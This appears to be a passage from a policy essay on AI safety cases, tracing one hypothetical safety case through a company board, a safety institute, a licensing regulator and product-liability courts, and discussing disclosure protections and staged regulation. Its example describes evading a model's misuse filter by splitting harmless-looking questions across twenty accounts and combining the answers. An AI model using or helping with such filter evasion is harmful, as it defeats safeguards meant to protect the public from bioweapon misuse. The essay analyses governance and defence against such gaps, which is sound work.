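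### One safety case before four readers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can substantially help users design viruses. According to its safety case, a filter blocks dangerous requests. A red team tried 2,000 attacks, each within a single conversation, and the filter stopped all but three. Nobody tested whether someone could get past the filter by spreading harmless-looking questions over twenty accounts and combining the answers. The engineer writing the safety case thinks there is a one in five chance that this would work, and testing it would take six weeks.

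She writes all of this down, including her estimate, for the company's board. The board can postpone the launch, which might cost $60 million in sales. It can also restrict the model to customers whose identity the company has checked, or release the model and run the test afterwards. The estimate is useful because the best choice depends on how likely the attack is to succeed, and it is also a record of what the directors knew.

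The company then offers the safety case to a government safety institute. Its lawyers remove the estimate, which they consider speculative, and list the twenty-account attack under "future work". An official notices the entry, and the institute's testers make the attack work in four days. The company now has to deal with a demonstrated fault instead of a guess. It will probably fix the fault if that takes a week, but if it takes four months, the company may launch anyway, and the institute can object but not stop it.

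A licensing regulator should refuse an application with a gap like this, so the company can no longer leave the test for later. The company may run the test before applying, as advocates of licensing hope. It may instead apply to supply only verified laboratories, with one account each, so that the attack no longer applies. Or it may call its red-teaming "extensive" and hope the reviewers don't ask what it covered. The burden of proof helps only if the reviewers think of the missing test. Otherwise, the company gets official approval for a model with a gap in its safeguards.

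Now suppose the model goes on sale and someone uses twenty accounts to make a virus that kills 40 people. The victims' families sue, and their lawyers obtain the versions of the safety case that went to the board, the institute and the regulator. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that American product liability law lets claimants use a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses to prove what the company knew or could have foreseen. It adds that courts expect a professional developer to take as much care as its expertise allows.

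By this stage the engineer cannot retract anything, and the board's version would be strong evidence that the company foresaw the attack. The differences between the versions could do even more damage, because jurors would see a one in five chance of failure in one document and "future work" in another.

### Where the roles conflict

A company that expects lawsuits may avoid writing down the engineer's estimate, even though the board needs it. Outside reviews can add to the problem because, according to *Catastrophic Liability*, courts would probably consider a developer's actual practices whether they were revealed by public information, audits or subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence).

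The company also cannot rely on its competitors having the same gap. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case in which an American court held a tug owner liable for cargo lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, and the court did not accept as a defence that most other owners failed to provide them too. Even if no AI developer tests attacks that use several accounts, a court may decide that this one should have. In the safety case, the engineer names the test and states how long it would take.

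Companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if a regulator can punish them for what they tell the institute. Suppose the institute's advice is worth $2 million to a company, because the testers find faults before criminals do. If sharing creates a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty, New York's maximum for a first violation, the expected cost is $100,000 and the company should still share. But the EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million on a turnover of $20 billion. Even a 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $6 million, three times what the advice is worth. A penalty large enough to change a company's behaviour may therefore stop it from talking openly to the institute.

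Other combinations work better, such as regulation backed by liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts treat a breach of safety regulations as strong evidence of negligence. The threat of damages therefore gives companies another reason to comply, which is most useful when a regulator would struggle to detect the breach. Since compliance is usually not a complete defence, companies also have a reason to address dangers that the regulator missed.

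Bengio and colleagues also propose that governments hold developers liable if their safety claims turn out to be false. On its own, this would encourage developers to make vague claims. A licensing regulator can refuse vague claims, so this liability would work better alongside licensing than alongside voluntary sharing.

### Protecting disclosure

Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake, for example by flying below the assigned altitude, can report it to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the report. If the pilot reports within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, though it may still find that a violation occurred. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate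 violations.

An AI law could similarly let developers send safety cases to an institute and forbid the regulator from basing penalties on them. But anonymity would be hard to preserve. NASA receives reports from very many pilots, whereas people in the AI industry could probably guess which of five companies had described a particular filter. Another difference is that the pilot made a mistake, while the company in the example knew about the gap and chose to launch. If the law protected that choice, a company could escape responsibility for a danger by reporting it in advance.

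It would be better to protect the disclosure but not the decision to release. American law makes a similar distinction after air accidents. People who sue for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report as evidence, but they can generally use its investigators' factual reports. Under such a rule, the families in the example could not quote the engineer's estimate, but they could still obtain the red team's records and show that the company never tested attacks from several accounts.

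The families would lose useful evidence, which is a serious drawback. A legislature might accept this if it led companies to disclose the gaps in their safety cases. The legislature could also limit the protection to companies that fix a reported gap, or restrict the model, within a set time.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing that developers who choose to be certified by private bodies be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. The engineer could then be frank with the certifier, but the families would probably have no claim against the company, as under the first version of SB 813.

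To make silence less rewarding, Ramakrishnan suggests that courts let a claimant reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to an intentional crime. A company whose agents broke into a hospital on their own then could not rely on having kept no records. The change would probably help less in the virus example, where a customer committed the crime.

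Bengio and colleagues also want regulators to require whistleblower protections. An engineer could then tell the regulator if the safety case it received left out something the board had read.

### GovAI's staged path

GovAI's recommendations would ease some of these conflicts by introducing the roles gradually. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start with their next generation of models. Early safety cases could simply spell out the arguments already implicit in safety frameworks and in model cards, the reports companies publish about their models.

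Developers would next share safety cases with governments voluntarily. Reporting would then become compulsory, and regulators would gain enforcement powers if evidence showed that future models posed serious risks. Until regulators had those powers, developers would risk less by being frank with them, though a court could still see what the developers had written.

Buhl and colleagues set no timetable for using safety cases to check compliance, but they say this use is more likely to be appropriate if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, basic best practices exist, and the regulator can review the cases effectively. The first condition makes the other two harder to meet, because rapid progress makes practices obsolete and gives officials less time to learn. The process could therefore stall at the reporting stage just as models become dangerous enough to justify enforcement.

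Miotti and Wasil had earlier objected that voluntary commitments would let companies keep scaling indefinitely. The same could happen on GovAI's path, since developers can point to what they already do voluntarily whenever someone proposes a law.

The path may also be too slow if Miotti and Wasil were right about the danger. Suppose that, starting in October 2024, the steps from internal use to sharing, then to compulsory reporting, and then to enforcement took eighteen months each. Enforcement would begin in April 2029, about six months after the end of their two-to-five-year period.

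Events up to late 2026 only partly support the objection. The US federal reporting duty lapsed, but three states and the EU moved from voluntary commitments to legal duties. None of them, however, required a full safety case.

To keep the process moving, Bengio and colleagues propose that stricter requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches capability milestones and relax if progress slows. For example, a legislature could require reporting now and make approval compulsory 90 days after any model completes a specified set of cyberattacks without human help. Legislators who thought a model was unlikely to reach that milestone could still support the law, since they would not expect approval to become compulsory.

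A safety institute should probably run the tests that determine when a model has reached the milestone, because developers would have a reason to test less thoroughly if the law relied on their own tests. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, this did not trigger a licensing requirement. OpenAI might have been slower to reach that conclusion if it had triggered one.

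The government would also have to hire reviewers in advance, or the regulator would gain powers it could not use competently. A later legislature could still repeal the trigger, but opponents of regulation would have to win a vote to do so, whereas on GovAI's path they only have to prevent a vote.
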